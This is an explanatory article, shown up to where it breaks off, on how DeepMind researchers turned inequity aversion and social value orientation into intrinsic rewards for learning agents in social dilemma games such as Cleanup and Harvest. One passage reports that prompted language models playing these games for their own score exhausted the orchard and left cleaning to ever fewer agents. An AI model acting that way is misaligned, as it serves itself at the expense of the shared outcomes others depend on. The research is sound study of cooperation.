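# Inequity aversion and social value orientation as designed rewards in multi-agent learning

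## Social dilemmas as learning problems, and what is added to the reward

Inequity aversion is a dislike of unequal outcomes. Social value orientation is how a person prefers to split outcomes between themselves and others. Economists developed the first idea and social psychologists the second, to describe people who do not simply take as much as they can get. In 2018 and 2020, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, turned each idea into a reward for computer programs that learn by trial and error. When each program learns only from its own gains, the group tends to ruin whatever resource it shares. The researchers wanted to prevent this and to find out what lets human groups do better.

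The programs are reinforcement learning agents. An agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over millions of repetitions, it shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. The rule it learns for choosing actions from observations is called a policy. The agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, the default in the earliest experiments below, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of the same reward now.

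In a multi-agent game, formally called a Markov game, several agents act at once in a shared world, and the world's next state depends on all their actions. Each agent sees only the part of the map around it and learns from its own payoffs. It treats the other agents as part of its environment, which keeps changing because they are learning too.

### The prisoner's dilemma, stretched over time

The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest game in which private and group interest conflict. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses a version in which two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. A player gets one more point by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both defect, each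 gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would have gotten by cooperating.

Two motives push towards defection here, and it helps to keep them apart. Greed is the gain from exploiting a cooperator (4 beats 3). Fear is the gain from not being the one exploited (1 beats 0). Two other classic games contain only one of them:

| Game | Cooperate, other defects | Cooperate, other cooperates | Defect, other defects | Defect, other cooperates | Motive to defect |
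| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | greed and fear |
| Stag Hunt | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | fear |
| Chicken | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | greed |

In a table like this, cooperating is a single move. In a game that lasts a thousand steps, no single move is cooperative, because a step to the left may be part of a generous plan or a greedy one. Leibo and colleagues therefore label whole policies as cooperative or defecting. They have policies from a cooperative set and a defecting set play complete episodes in each pairing, and enter the average payoffs in the four cells. If these payoffs satisfy the inequalities of a social dilemma, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

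In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each and can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival from the game. Hitting a rival earns no reward in itself. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples were scarce and seldom where they were plentiful. Larger neural networks made the agents more aggressive, since aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples. In Wolfpack, a hunting game where hunting together is the harder skill to learn, larger networks made agents more cooperative. Both games can reduce to the same prisoner's dilemma, so what agents learn depends on how hard each behavior is to learn as well as on the payoffs.

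### Cleanup and Harvest

Most experiments on fairness terms use two games described in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). Five agents move on a grid, and each sees a window of 15 by 15 squares. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. Every agent also has a fining beam. When the beam hits another agent, the user loses 1 and the target loses 50, but a miss has no penalty. There are no other rewards or penalties.

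In Cleanup, apples grow in a field supplied with water by a river some distance away. On each step, new waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until waste covers 40% of it. Apples grow more slowly as waste accumulates, and past a certain level they stop growing. An episode begins just past that level, so no agent can earn any reward until one walks to the river and cleans. Cleaning itself earns no reward, and the apples that grow as a result go to whichever agents are in the field. This makes Cleanup a public goods dilemma, because everyone can benefit from the work of the agent that cleans.

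In Harvest, agents collect apples from an orchard whose regrowth depends on how many apples they leave. An empty spot regrows its apple with probability 0.05 per step if three or more apples remain nearby, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and never with none. An agent in front of the last apple in its area gains a reward of 1 by taking it. If it holds back, the area can recover, but the next agent to pass may take the apple anyway. This is a commons dilemma, in which each agent is tempted to use up a shared resource. HarvestPatch, a variant from *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020), divides the orchard into separate patches, and a patch never regrows once its last apple is taken.

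Cooperation requires effort in Cleanup and restraint in Harvest. In both games, the selfish choice brings an immediate reward and causes damage later. Discounting makes that later loss count for less, and a learner has difficulty connecting it with the action that caused it.

### How a Schelling diagram shows a dilemma

Five players do not fit in a table of four cells. Researchers use a chart that goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. The horizontal axis gives k, the number of *other* agents who cooperate. One line, C(k), gives the payoff to an agent that joins the cooperators, and a second line, D(k), the payoff to an agent that defects. Wherever D lies above C, an agent gains by defecting. With N players, the game is a sequential social dilemma under these conditions:

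1. C(N−1) > D(0): everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting.
2. C(N−1) > C(0): cooperating among cooperators beats cooperating alone.
3. D(k) > C(k) when few others cooperate (fear), or when many do (greed), or both.

The two payoff lines for Cleanup can't be derived by hand, so Hughes and colleagues measured them, which required making some agents cooperate and others defect. In Harvest, they made cooperators by barring some agents from picking where apples were sparse. In Cleanup, they made defectors by removing some agents' ability to clean, and gave the rest a small share of the group's reward. Both games met the conditions for a social dilemma. In Cleanup, the motive to defect is greed, because when the other four agents clean, the fifth earns more by staying among the apples. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025)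 reports that human players face the same incentive.

Harvest is less settled. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a fast reimplementation of nine such games, found greed in their version of Cleanup but only fear in Harvest, where an agent does better by cooperating as long as everybody else does. In the diagram for a similar game in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), defecting yields a higher return however many others cooperate. The results probably differ because the two works used different policies and different versions of the game. A Schelling diagram depends on the policies chosen as cooperators and defectors as well as on the game, so whether a game is a dilemma depends on both.

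### What agents do on material payoffs alone

The material payoff, called extrinsic reward in the technical literature, is what the game itself gives a player, such as 1 for an apple. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) was the first thorough study of how learners behave when they receive only this payoff. Its game was a forerunner of Harvest in which the beam removed its target from the map for 25 steps instead of imposing a fine.

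A single agent on a small map learned to harvest apples sustainably, but groups at first did not. For about 900 episodes the agents wandered and picked the apples they came across, and the supply stayed healthy. Then they became good at picking and depleted it. At the low point they collected fewer than half as many apples per episode as they had at the start, when they were acting at random. After roughly 1,500 episodes the harvest recovered, eventually to slightly above its starting level, because the agents had learned to shoot each other off the map with a beam, which left fewer of them harvesting at any moment. When the researchers disabled the beam, the learned policies were much less sustainable. On maps with walls and a single entrance to each region, the first agent to learn how to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time.

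So material payoffs alone can sustain a commons, at least where agents can physically exclude one another. The fining beam in the later games does not allow this, because a fined agent stays on the map and keeps picking apples. Hughes and colleagues found that plain learners did not reach a good group outcome in either game. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five for each episode. Their selfish populations reached a mean collective return (the total material payoff of the group) of 587.6 in HarvestPatch and −9.9 in Cleanup. Apples only add to the total, so the negative figure means that fines outweighed the harvest. The agents fined each other constantly early in training and soon learned to stop, but they made no further progress.

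The "selfish" agents in McKee and colleagues' study had a social value orientation of 0°, meaning a target split with everything for oneself. The study does not report switching the added term off, so it may still have affected their reward. Guo and colleagues provide a clearer baseline because they include agents with no added term. These earned 0 in Cleanup and 67 in the open version of Harvest, while agents that all received one common reward earned 970 and 420, so much higher scores were possible. Prompted language models showed a similar failure in *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, played variants of both games for their own score. Every team exhausted the orchard, and the cleaning mostly fell to fewer and fewer agents.

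### Adding to the reward

The remedy that concerns us changes the agent and leaves the rules of the game alone. The designer adds an intrinsic reward, a term computed inside the agent, which here depends on how others fare. The agent then learns to maximise the subjective reward:

subjective reward = material payoff + intrinsic reward

Inequity aversion subtracts a penalty from an agent's reward for gaps between its payoffs and those of others, while social value orientation subtracts a penalty for deviating from a target split of payoffs. Researchers still judge the group by its material payoffs (apples and fines).

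Such a term can turn the prisoner's dilemma above into something like Stag Hunt for the learner, even though the game's own payoffs stay the same. Suppose the term subtracts 2 points from any player who finishes ahead of the other. Exploiting a cooperator then yields 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from cooperating, so two cooperators no longer have a reason to defect out of greed. Fear is still a reason to defect, because against a defector, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0.

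Three terms need to be distinguished, because success at one is easily reported as success at another. Cooperation is behavior that raises the group's total reward but reduces the agent's own, or risks doing so, as when an agent stops collecting apples to clean the river.

Fairness concerns how the group divides the total. The usual measure is the equality score, one minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' payoffs, which is 1 when all earn the same and 0.2 when one agent out of five takes everything. The two come apart in the HarvestPatch results of McKee and colleagues. Populations with an altruistic orientation of 90° earned 1552.7, far more than the selfish ones, but scored 0.29 on equality, because a few agents collected nearly all of it. The selfish populations scored 0.90. They had ruined the orchard and shared the little they got almost evenly. (Whether an even split is what fairness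 means is a further matter, and the two reward terms do not agree on it.)

A norm is a pattern of conduct that members of a group expect of one another and enforce. "One harvester to a patch" would be a norm if agents counted on it and fined whoever crowded in. In the same experiments, agents with a higher social value orientation kept more distance from others, which protected the patches. McKee and colleagues call this a convention. They measured the distance but did not show that any agent enforced it, so it does not meet this definition of a norm.

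Hughes and colleagues present their results as helping to explain how large-scale cooperation may emerge and persist among people. That is a strong conclusion to draw from simple grid games, and it depends on how one interprets the order of events. Agents trained only on material payoffs fail at Cleanup and Harvest. When a designer adds a penalty for unequal outcomes or a preferred split of rewards to what the agents optimize, some groups succeed. Other methods reach cooperation without such a term, which complicates the comparison. Even setting those methods aside, it is unclear whether the fairness was already in the game or came from the designer.

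## Inequity aversion as a reward term

The penalty for unequal outcomes comes from economics. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) sought to explain with one model several laboratory results that seemed to contradict each other. When one person proposes how to split a sum of money and another can accept or refuse, about 70 percent of proposals offer the other person 40 to 50 percent. When nine people compete to make the best offer to a tenth, the offers climb within a few rounds until the tenth person gets everything. In public goods experiments, where each player decides how much to pay into a common pot, 73 percent of 1,042 subjects paid nothing in the last round. But when players could pay to punish each other in one experiment, about 80 percent contributed all they had. Fehr and Schmidt argued that some people dislike inequality, that the rest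 are selfish, and that the rules of the game determine which kind of person shapes the result.

### The function, term by term

For player i in a group of n players with money payoffs x, the utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ/(n−1) · Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/(n−1) · Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where both sums run over every other player j. The first term is the player's own money. The α term adds up how far ahead each richer player is, ignores everyone poorer, divides by the number of other players and subtracts the result times α. This is disadvantageous inequity aversion, or envy for short. The β term does the same for the players who have less, and it is advantageous inequity aversion, or guilt. Dividing by n − 1 keeps the two penalties equally important in small and large groups.

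Suppose five players earn 10, 6, 6, 2 and 0. A player with 6 is behind one player by 4 and ahead of two others by 4 and 6. That player's utility is 6 − α(4/4) − β(10/4), or 6 − α − 2.5β. The gap between the player with 10 and the player with 0 does not affect it. Fehr and Schmidt call this inequity aversion self-centered, because each player minds only the gaps between themselves and others.

Fehr and Schmidt also assume that β lies between 0 and 1 and is no larger than α, since people seem to mind being behind more than being ahead. At β = 0.5, a player who is ahead of one other person is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it over. At β = 1, the player would throw a dollar away just to shrink the lead, which they find implausible. They set no upper limit on α because they think some people are very envious. With α = 4, for example, a player who is behind will give up one dollar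 if this costs the richer player (1 + α)/α = $1.25.

The function makes two predictions about the public goods game that matter for the later experiments. Each dollar in the pot returns *a* dollars to every player, where *a* is less than 1. For each dollar contributed, a player gets back *a*, plus at most β from the reduced inequality, so anyone with *a* + β below 1 contributes nothing. A few such players can stop everyone else from contributing, because the others would end up with less than them if they contributed. With four players and *a* = 0.5, one such player is enough to stop the other three.

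The other prediction is that in games with punishment, a single player who minds inequality enough can get everyone to contribute. This player must be willing to cooperate when others do (a + β of at least 1) and envious enough to make the threat of punishment credible, which requires the cost of taking one dollar from a free rider to be below α/((n−1)(1+α)). Without punishment, guilt is a fragile basis for cooperation because enough other players must share it.

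### Envy and guilt in a prisoner's dilemma

In an example prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator it exploits gets 0. (The arithmetic is our own.) Inequity aversion leaves the equal payoffs unchanged. The gap of 5 in the unequal outcome lowers the defector's utility to 5 − 5β and the exploited cooperator's to −5α.

If both players cooperate, a player who switches to defecting gets 5 − 5β instead of 3. Neither gains from switching once β reaches 0.4, so mutual cooperation becomes stable. If both defect, a player who switches to cooperating gets −5α instead of 1. That is a loss for every α, so mutual defection stays stable too. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the utilities are:

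| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 3 | −5 |
| Defect | 2.5 | 1 |

This is a Stag Hunt, because the guilt term removes greed (the incentive to defect against a cooperator) and leaves fear that the other player will defect as the only reason to defect.

Envy makes the fear worse. If β = 0.5 and α = 0, cooperating is the better choice when the other player cooperates with a probability above 67 percent. If α = 1, that threshold rises to 92 percent. Fehr and Schmidt likewise conclude that in the public goods game without punishment, cooperation is harder to sustain the more players mind being exploited.

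When players move simultaneously, cooperation requires both to have a β above 0.4. If only one does, the other always defects, and the guilty player's best reply is to defect too. One guilty player can be enough if the selfish player moves first. If the selfish player knows that the second player is guilty enough to answer cooperation with cooperation, the selfish player gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Fehr and Schmidt point to experiments in which first movers cooperate much more often than players who move simultaneously.

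### From one payoff to a thousand steps

The inequity aversion function takes one final payoff per player, but an episode of Cleanup or Harvest lasts 1,000 steps, and two agents rarely pick an apple on the same step. Hughes and colleagues saw this as the main obstacle to using the function in these games. Suppose one agent eats an apple on every odd step and another on every even step. They do equally well, but comparing their rewards step by step gives a gap of 1 at every step, the same as if one agent ate an apple on every step and the other never ate.

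Their solution is to compare smoothed rewards. Each agent j has a running total e that starts at zero in every episode and changes as follows:

eⱼ(t) = γλ · eⱼ(t−1) + rⱼ(t)

At each step the old total shrinks by the factor γλ, and the agent's new material payoff r is added to it. Here γ is the discount factor and λ is a second number that the designer sets. The form resembles an eligibility trace, a standard device in reinforcement learning for keeping a fading record of recent events. If γλ is 0.975, the totals of the two agents who take turns build up to about 20 each, and the gap between them, which is never more than 1, settles at about 0.5. If one agent eats on every step and the other never does, the gap between their totals grows towards 40. (This is our arithmetic.)

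The subjective reward of agent i at step t is then

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(N−1) · Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(N−1) · Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

Later papers such as *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) and *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) write it this way. The equation published by Hughes and colleagues differs slightly. Both totals in its β term have the subscript j, so the formula, read literally, subtracts another agent's total from itself and guilt is always zero.

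The same slip appears in an earlier version of *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). That version also multiplies each running total by the current step's reward, which the published equation does not. The intended meaning is clear enough, because both versions describe β as the weight on doing better than others.

To compute its penalty, an agent needs the smoothed reward of every other agent. Hughes and colleagues supply these values and also let each agent observe them on every step, so an agent that sees only a small window of the map has exact, current information about the rewards of agents far outside it. Fehr and Schmidt also assume that players can work out who earns what, but this is easy to arrange in a laboratory experiment because everyone knows the payoff rules.

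Both 2026 papers object to this assumption. Demir and colleagues point out that such information is often unavailable outside a simulation, and they report that agents restricted to local feedback can do about as well. They also find that the term can go wrong when agents have unequal opportunities. Mohamed and colleagues have each agent learn to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then apply that predictor to those of the other agents.

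In their version of Cleanup, inequity-averse agents that used these estimates collected more than agents that saw the true rewards, and the worst-off agent got more than twice as much. In Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards had the highest collective return, but almost all of the extra went to one agent. So cooperation doesn't depend on seeing the others' rewards. Their method still gives each agent everyone else's observations and actions during training, which is also a strong assumption.

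### Why a guilt weight of 0.05 is not small

Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. In the 1999 function, a β of 0.05 would have little effect. In the prisoner's dilemma above, it would reduce the lone defector's payoff from 5 to 4.75, and defecting would still be the better choice.

But the two formulas apply β to different quantities. Fehr and Schmidt compare final payoffs once. In the version for games over time, the agent receives each apple's reward once, on the step when it eats the apple, but the apple stays in the running total for many steps and counts towards the penalty on each one.

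Hughes and colleagues don't state the values of γ and λ, so our illustrative calculation uses the decay factor of 0.975 from *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up that uses the same two games. An apple adds 1 to the total at first, then 0.975, then about 0.951, and so on, which sums to 1/(1 − 0.975) = 40. An agent that steadily earns 1 more per step than another therefore builds up a gap of 40. Multiplying that gap by 0.05 gives a penalty of 2 per step, against an extra income of 1.

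So β = 0.05 acts like a β of 2 in the original function, well above Fehr and Schmidt's limit of 1, beyond which a person would throw money away to reduce a lead. Discounting weakens the penalties because they arrive later than the apple. With a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier is about 29 and the effective β is about 1.4, still above 1. By the same reasoning, α = 5 acts like an envy weight of roughly 150 to 200.

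A condition in the paper's appendix shows that an effective weight above 1 makes a difference. We keep β for the guilt weight, which the appendix calls α. Over a period too short for anyone's behavior to affect the apple supply, a defector earns d and a cooperator earns a smaller amount c. Suppose k of an agent's N − 1 fellow players cooperate.

- If the agent cooperates, it gets c. It isn't ahead of anyone, and with guilt alone it pays no penalty for being behind.
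- If it defects, it gets d, but it is now ahead of k agents by d − c each. Its subjective reward is d − β(d − c)k/(N−1).

Defecting is worse than cooperating when the penalty exceeds the extra income, that is, when β(d − c)k/(N−1) > d − c. Dividing both sides by d − c gives k/(N−1) > 1/β, so cooperators must make up more than 1/β of the rest of the group.

If β is below 1, no group can satisfy this, because the fraction would have to be above 1. The original function could therefore never make an agent hold back in a game where holding back brings nothing in the short run. Smoothing makes it possible, and how easily depends on the decay factor. For β = 0.05 and a steady gap, leaving aside discounting, our arithmetic gives:

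| Decay factor γλ | A steady gap grows | β = 0.05 acts like | Share of the others who must cooperate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 10-fold | 0.5 | impossible |
| 0.95 | 20-fold | 1 | impossible |
| 0.975 | 40-fold | 2 | more than half |
| 0.99 | 100-fold | 5 | more than a fifth |

Readers can't tell from β = 0.05 alone how strong the agents' aversion to inequality is, because the effect of guilt also depends on the decay factor. Changing that factor by a few hundredths can determine whether guilt restrains any agent. In a group of five with a decay factor of 0.975, guilt alone keeps an agent from defecting only if at least three of the other four are already cooperating.

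### Guilt in Cleanup

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents, each learning independently with a standard algorithm, A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). They tested guilt and envy separately and compared each with agents that had neither.

In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents reached a large collective return without needing fines. Two of the five consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. Hughes and colleagues attribute this to how easily an agent can find the right behavior through trial and error. An agent that is ahead receives a penalty on every step, and the quickest way to shrink it is to clean, because cleaning grows apples that the others eat. The penalty therefore steers the agent towards the one activity the group lacks.

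Envy had no such effect in Cleanup. An envious agent can fine the others, but a fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive. It may push the fined agent to try something new, but cleaning is only one of many options.

The two cleaners do not fit the short-term condition. With an effective β of 2, an agent would need three cooperating companions before guilt outweighed the extra apples, but at most two agents in these groups did the bulk of the cleaning. This is probably because the condition leaves out later consequences. An agent that cleans in Cleanup can eat some of the resulting apples itself, and if too few agents clean, there are no apples for anyone. The condition shows when guilt is enough by itself, but a group can manage with less guilt when cleaning also benefits the cleaner.

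Guilt worked only when most of the group had it, as one would expect from Fehr and Schmidt's analysis of the game without punishment. A selfish agent among guilty ones has no reason to leave the apple field, and the guilty agents have no motive to fine it, so they keep cleaning while it eats.

### Envy in Harvest

In Harvest the results were reversed. Five guilty agents did only slightly better than plain learners on collective return, apples eaten and sustainability, which measures how late in the episode the agents collect their rewards on average. Cooperating in Harvest means leaving certain apples alone, and who is ahead at any moment depends on where apples are growing. Guilt is therefore a noisy signal of which apples to leave.

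Envy led to a much larger improvement, even when only one of the five agents was envious. That agent used its beam to fine agents that took too much, and the orchard lasted. The fine comes when and where an agent takes too much, so the other agents learn not to overharvest, including those with no aversion to inequality.

The envious agent fires so readily because it gives up only 1 point to take 50 from a rival, or 0.02 per point. Under Fehr and Schmidt's condition, a single enforcer with α = 5 in a group of five would give up as much as 0.21 per point. The smoothed totals add to the incentive. With a decay factor of 0.975, an envious agent that steadily trails one rival by a tenth of an apple per step loses 5 points of subjective reward on every step, while an apple is worth 1, so it has little incentive to do anything but reduce the gap. Both calculations are ours, and Fehr and Schmidt's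 condition comes from a different game, so they only give a sense of scale.

Each punishing hit reduces the group's return by 51 points, the value of 51 apples. Hughes and colleagues report that the groups lost huge amounts to fines, and call the way envy produces cooperation in Harvest "grossly inefficient". The loss is the gap between the number of apples eaten and the collective return, which includes the fines. Hughes and colleagues compare this to laboratory experiments in which people also pay heavily to punish each other. The envious agent was therefore very good for the orchard, but less good for the agents' collective return.

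*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives more reason for caution about Harvest. It describes a false solution to the game, in which one agent never learns to collect apples. With one fewer harvester, the orchard lasts longer and the group's total goes up, although no agent has learned restraint. The researchers discarded such runs and report that Hughes and colleagues had done the same. This is sensible, because otherwise a failure to learn would count as cooperation, but it means that the published curves describe a selected subset of the training runs.

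*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) trains inequity-averse agents as a baseline for a new method. In Harvest, their collective reward rose steeply early in training, peaked, and then fell behind that of the new method, as did the reward of the baseline without any fairness term. Both baselines' rewards also declined within an episode, a sign that the agents were overpicking. Equality scores were high for every method. These results do not overturn the original finding, since a different implementation or different weights could explain the difference, but they show that adding an inequity-aversion term doesn't guarantee a sustainable harvest.

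### Delaying the signal

Hughes and colleagues argue that the term, besides changing what agents want, helps with the learning problem described earlier, in which the damage comes too late for an agent to connect it with the act. An agent that defects pulls ahead of the others within a few steps, so the inequality penalty would come soon after the act and serve as an "early warning system" for the later damage.

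Delivering the same intrinsic reward later removed the benefit of guilt in Cleanup. In Harvest, envy led to effective policing only when the reward coincided with the overconsumption.

The test supports their explanation. If the term worked only by making equal outcomes more valuable overall, a delay would matter much less, because the agent would still receive the same total penalties. The benefit disappeared, which suggests that the agents depend on the timing of the penalties.

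This does not show that the signal has to be about fairness. An immediate penalty for picking the last apple in an area would also arrive at the right time, without any comparison between agents. Hughes and colleagues describe punishment in Harvest as "a valuable shaping reward", meaning an extra reward that a designer adds to guide a learner towards a goal. Inequality is a useful signal in these two games partly because an agent that is pulling ahead is usually also doing damage.

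### Button games modeled on the dictator game

Hughes and colleagues also tried to check the term against human behavior. In the dictator game, one person receives money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. A selfish player would give nothing, but most people give between 10 and 50 percent. Hughes and colleagues built three small games in which two agents occupy separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button:

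| Game | Apples at the start | What the button does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dictate apples | all in the left room | the left agent sends every apple it has not yet eaten to the right room |
| Give apples | twice as many on the left | the left agent adds apples on the right, at no cost to itself |
| Take apples | twice as many on the left | the right agent removes every apple the left agent has not yet collected |

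A selfish agent has no reason to press any of these buttons, and plain learners behaved accordingly. Guilty agents pressed significantly more often in the Dictate and Give games, even though pressing in the Dictate game could only reduce their own material payoff. Envious agents pressed in the Take game, which lowered the other agent's payoff without raising their own.

These results confirm that the agents learned the behavior their subjective reward encouraged, and that the smoothed version of the function still behaves like the original in simple cases. They are weaker evidence about people, because the agents gave up apples after the designers had given them a penalty for being ahead.

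The function also predicts the size of human gifts poorly. If a dictator splits a fixed sum and β is below 0.5, giving away a dollar lowers the dictator's utility more than the reduced inequality raises it, so the dictator gives nothing. If β is above 0.5, the dictator gives exactly half. A gift of 20 or 30 percent is optimal only when β is exactly 0.5, and then every gift from nothing to half is equally good. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that dictator experiments suggest a nonlinear aversion to being ahead in a fair number of people. According to *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, no one had compared learning agents with human players in Cleanup before the paper's own experiment in 2025.

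### Limits and the reviewers' doubts

Hughes and colleagues list three limitations. Their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", so cooperation worked only when the whole population was guilty. Their agents respond to past outcomes instead of predicting future ones, which causes problems in games where luck plays a large part. The designer also has to get the mix of agent types right, especially in games with lopsided outcomes.

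Mohamed and colleagues give an example of the problem with comparing past outcomes. An agent that has just cleaned the river has a low running total of rewards, so it looks worse off than the others, even though apples will soon grow for it. Guilty agents in the apple field then receive a penalty for being ahead of an agent that may be about to catch up. Mohamed and colleagues add an estimate of each agent's future rewards to the comparison, and inequity aversion worked best with this addition in their experiments.

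One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Hughes and colleagues had other doubts, complaining that it had no theoretical results and that the experiments did not show that inequity aversion helps beyond selected games and settings. "The results seem cherry-picking to me," the reviewer wrote. After the rebuttal, the reviewer adjusted the score and praised the clearer motivation, but still did not see why the payoffs in a Schelling diagram should change linearly with the number of cooperators. The question is fair for Harvest, where an area that loses its last apple never recovers, so the effect of one more defector can be small or very large.

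Another reviewer recommended accepting the paper but asked why a designer who controls all the agents, as in robot soccer, would not simply have them maximise their joint reward. The published paper answers that this does not work well because of the lazy agent problem, in which some agents learn to do little while others earn the shared reward. Later evidence is less clear-cut. In Guo and colleagues' version of Cleanup, as the previous section reported, agents with a common reward did far better than agents learning from their own payoffs.

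The same reviewer considered a designer who controls only some of the agents. Guilt looks like a bad idea in that case, because the other agents can exploit it. If the aim was instead to study how such a preference could evolve, the reviewer wanted to see what each type of agent earns in a mixed group, since evolution would favor whichever type earns more. The paper's remark about exploitable agents suggests that in Cleanup a selfish agent would collect more apples than the guilty agents who clean the river for it.

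## Social value orientation as a reward term

Inequity aversion gives an agent a reason to avoid reward gaps in either direction, but no reason to prefer that others earn more than it does. Social value orientation represents a wider range of preferences with a single angle. Psychologists had measured it in people for decades before McKee and colleagues turned it into a reward term.

### The ring of orientations

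Psychologists represent a person's social value orientation as a direction on a graph, with the person's own outcome on the horizontal axis and another person's outcome on the vertical axis. An individualistic person cares only about their own outcome, which corresponds to 0°. A prosocial (or cooperative) person gives both outcomes equal weight, at 45°, and a purely altruistic person cares only about the other's outcome, at 90°. A competitive person is at −45° because they count the other person's gain as a loss. All possible directions together form the ring.

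The angle amounts to a pair of weights. A person at angle θ picks the option with the highest value of

cos θ × own outcome + sin θ × other's outcome

The ring measure estimates the angle from 24 choices between two ways of dividing money between oneself and another person. *Ring Measure of Social Values*, a reference entry from the University of British Columbia's Sauder School of Business, gives an example in which option A pays the chooser $14.50 and takes $3.90 from the other person, while option B pays the chooser $13.00 and takes $7.00 from the other. Option B is worse for both people, and its only attraction is that it widens the chooser's lead from $18.40 to $20. Adding up all 24 choices gives an arrow whose direction is the person's orientation and whose length shows how consistently they chose.

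Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, replaced the either-or choices with sliders. Each of six items offers a range of splits. In one of them, the person keeps any amount from 50 to 100, and the other person gets 150 minus that amount. The score is

angle = arctan((average given to other − 50) / (average kept − 50))

A perfect altruist keeps 70 on average and gives 86.7, for an angle of arctan(36.7/20), or about 61°. A perfect competitor scores about −16°. The slider therefore covers a narrower range of angles than the ring. The agent experiments below use the ring's angles, so slider scores do not translate directly into them.

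Murphy and colleagues tested 56 people in three sessions a week apart, using the slider, the ring measure and an older nine-item test called the Triple-Dominance Measure. Averaged over all the tests, 59% of people came out as prosocial, 35% as individualistic and about 3% as competitive. The slider was the most reliable, putting 89% of people in the same category when they took it again, against 68% for the ring measure and 70% for the older test. Kuhlman, Lay and colleagues report only moderate correspondence between the slider and the Triple-Dominance Measure. When 100 other people took the slider test and then played a single anonymous prisoner's dilemma, the correlation between their angle and cooperating was a modest 0.24.

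Murphy and colleagues added nine items to their slider measure to separate two motives that both look prosocial, wanting the largest total even if it is shared unevenly and wanting an equal split even if the total is smaller. Of 79 people who chose prosocially throughout, 54% were closer to equality and 45% closer to the largest total. The main angle hardly distinguishes the two groups, because a perfectly equality-minded person scores about 37° and a person who maximises the total scores between 37° and 53°. An orientation of 45° can therefore mean either motive, and designers have built agents with both.

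### Given and effective payoffs

In 1978 the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut distinguished the given matrix of a game, which contains each person's outcomes before anyone considers the other person, from the effective matrix. The effective matrix contains the same outcomes as a player values them after taking the other person into account, and it predicts behavior better. *Self-Interest and Beyond* (Van Lange, De Cremer and colleagues, 2007) illustrates this with two people who like different films but want to go to the cinema together. Their tastes in film make up the given matrix. If one of them also cares about the other's evening, a film they would have rejected may become the better choice.

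Van Lange and colleagues list several such transformations. Applied to the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, in which a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator it exploits gets 0, they change the game as follows:

| What the player maximises | Both cooperate | Only the player cooperates | Only the player defects | Both defect | Best move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own outcome (the given matrix) | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | defect |
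| Joint outcome | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 | cooperate |
| The other's outcome | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | cooperate |
| Lead over the other | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0 | defect |
| Equality (minus the gap) | 0 | −5 | −5 | 0 | whatever the other does |

The two prosocial motives that Murphy and colleagues separated lead to different choices here. A player who maximises the joint outcome cooperates even with a defector, while one who minimises the gap between payoffs cooperates only with a cooperator, much like the inequity-averse player.

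McKee and colleagues built their agents on this theory. The material payoff corresponds to the given matrix and the subjective reward to the effective one. Van Lange and colleagues describe a person's orientation as a product of past interactions, open to change, and dependent on the partner and the situation. But in the agents, the designer sets the transformation from material payoff to subjective reward before training starts, and it never changes.

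### The reward angle

McKee and colleagues first turn the group's payoffs into an angle. For agent i, with own reward rᵢ and an average reward r̄₋ᵢ among all the others, the observed reward angle is

θ(R) = arctan(r̄₋ᵢ / rᵢ)

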